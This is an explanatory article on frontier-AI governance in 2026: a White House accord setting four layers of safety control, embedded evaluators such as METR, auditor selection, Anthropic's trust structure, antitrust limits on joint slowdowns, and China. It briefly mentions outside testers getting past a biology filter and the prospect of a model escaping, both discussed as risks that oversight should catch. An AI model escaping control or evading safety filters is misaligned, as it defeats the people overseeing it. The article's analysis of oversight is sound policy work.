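President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on 29 September. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

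The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord, in which each company agrees to four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee oversees all three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

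The text set no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
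| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for those controls into effect, and try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance |

If a company names its auditor, anyone can check whether it hired one by December 31, so these promises are easier to verify than a promise to be careful. The last promise is weaker, since the White House said the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet (quoted in CNA, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

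Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it. It sets no limit on the pace of development, no capability threshold and no condition under which a company must hold a model back. Suppose Alder signs, forms its team, hires an auditor and convenes its committee, and the auditor reports that outside testers still get past the biology filter. Alder has agreed to fix the filter, but not to delay the launch until it does.

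The auditor's task is also narrow. The auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a weak control that works as designed would pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, so the six companies' audits could all differ.

Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and it may develop further. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that governments might later turn the four layers into law. An auditor who already had access would also make a later agreement on pace easier to enforce, because rivals hold back for longer when each can quickly see if another breaks the agreement.

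### Outsiders with a desk inside

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. The two have similar access, but a bank supervisor works for the state and can order changes, while an evaluator can only report what it finds. A lab that breaks a rule in front of an evaluator risks bad publicity and perhaps the evaluator's resignation.

Anthropic began with METR in October 2026. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may object to these publicly as long as it doesn't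 reveal what they cover. Other evaluators get less:

| Tier | Access | Can it publish freely? |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Yes, apart from redactions that it can publicly challenge |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |

Amodei said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people interviewed by Reuters who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly softened its position. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions,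 and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports.

Some secrecy is reasonable, but the facts a lab most wants to protect are often the ones that show how dangerous its research is, as with Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study.

Outside investigators can get better access by persisting, as METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, did in an earlier inquiry. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring labs from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

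### Who chooses the auditor?

A lab that chooses its own reviewer can influence the review without changing a word of the report. Suppose a model isn't ready for release, and each of five auditors would independently have a 20% chance of wrongly passing it. If a regulator assigned one of them at random, the model would pass 20% of the time. If the lab could learn all five verdicts in advance and hire an auditor who would pass the model, it would pass 67% of the time. Labs can't usually learn an auditor's verdict before hiring, but they can read the auditor's earlier reports for signs of leniency.

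Money and personal ties raise similar doubts. METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but labs give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, objects that some of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky co-founded that organisation and is married to Anthropic's president. The piece also reports that Anthropic is paying $1 billion over five years to Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will supply evaluators. A reviewer who depends on a lab for money or access has a reason to avoid a quarrel with it, even if nobody at the lab asks for a favour, though such ties don't show that a finding is wrong.

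More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for independent review: control over findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. Contracts could provide all three, but the choice of reviewer is harder to settle by contract because the lab decides whom to sign with.

A standards body could make that choice instead. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed one led by the United States and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment. FINRA has power over brokers because most firms that deal with the public have to belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal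 agency oversees it. A voluntary body for AI would lack all three, so a lab that failed its tests could leave and lose only the credit it got for being a member.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to people outside the company, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Legislation could create such a duty. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives to require embedded evaluators at frontier labs. Anthropic's proposed law would require the largest developers to hire an independent evaluator within six months of its taking effect, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

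### Directors and trustees

A company can also give the power to stop a launch to people who don't profit from it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The November 2026 public offering left this arrangement in place, as Fortune described in October from the company's filing. A single share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the board seats the trust elects, so public shareholders have almost no control.

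This protects Anthropic's directors from being voted out by investors who dislike a costly delay, but it also leaves investors unable to remove directors who approve a reckless launch. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their financial interest in a launch but not their votes. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

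The Trust changes who supervises Anthropic's managers, but it doesn't bind the company to any particular safety rule. How much it helps depends on who the trustees are, what they know and whether they are willing to replace directors. The Trust's power has no end date, but the company's governing documents can be amended, so the arrangement is firmer than a policy that managers can revise but weaker than a law.

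The board committees in the White House accord are an even weaker outside check. They must be independent, but the accord gives no outsider a say in who sits on them. At a company with a controlling shareholder, committee members may owe their seats to the person they have to restrain. Such a committee can still be useful, because a director who has received a written warning can't later claim ignorance.

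### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly could look like an agreement to restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the outcome would depend on which of two tests a court applied. Some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal *per se*, meaning that the court doesn't ask whether they did any good. The court judges others under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. If a court saw a pacing agreement as a bare restriction on output, the safety argument would probably not make it legal.

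The antitrust risk therefore depends on the form of the agreement. It is greater for labs that promise to slow down together than for labs that jointly fund safety research and each set their own timetable. A federal statute on cooperative research offers some protection but covers only part of what the labs have in mind. Amodei wants the government to mediate or to grant a narrow waiver. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

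Their suspicion is fair, since a cartel would also like to produce less and call this responsible. A legislature could set the limit instead, so that the companies don't have to agree with each other on anything. The American Conservative objects that strict rules would then ruin young companies that can't afford to comply. Anthropic's proposal partly meets this objection by covering only developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The exemption is risky because a small company could one day train a dangerous model cheaply.

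Much of what a lab could do now raises no antitrust problem. Holland & Knight point out that embedded evaluators require no coordination between competitors, and a lab that sets its own pace isn't party to an agreement. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Matching promises are less clearly legal, because if each lab announced that it would slow down only if the others did, a court might treat the exchange of announcements as an agreement.

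### Developers in China

None of the American mechanisms can directly restrain a lab in China. Amodei accepts that this limits how far democracies can slow down. He argues that if American labs slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them and create a serious national security risk.

A limit of this kind still leaves room for a slowdown. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead and Chinese labs continue at the American labs' previous speed. American labs could then work at half speed for 16 months before Chinese labs caught up. With a four-month lead, they could do so for only eight months, and nobody can measure the lead precisely. If Chinese labs depend partly on copying American models, they would slow down too, and catching up would take longer. Amodei would protect the American lead with controls on chip exports and stronger measures against the theft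 and copying of models.

Cooperation is harder because China is supposed to join an agreement with countries that are trying to hold it back. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI through technological barriers, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release, and the hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. However, training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, which inspectors could count.

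The United States and China have taken a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline doesn't restrain anyone, but it could let one country find out whether the other had also seen a model escape.

### A government that prefers speed

The US government could enforce a common pace at home, but President Trump doesn't want one. Alberto reports that he rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". He also opposes federal AI legislation, and Congress is at an impasse. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms of the September accord as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

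This opposition doesn't prevent a lab from restraining itself. The administration hasn't ordered anyone to go faster, and in June it asked OpenAI to stagger a release. Anthropic postponed a training run in November, though no law required it to. But competitors may carry on when a lab pauses voluntarily, and the government declines to help with that problem.

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The law would apply even to companies that had never promised anything, and he wants states to remain free to go further. Congress has previously considered overriding state AI laws without passing federal rules to replace them. If it overrode California's and New York's laws in this way, American labs would lose their main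 legal duty to follow their own frameworks, and although the accord would remain, no court could enforce it.
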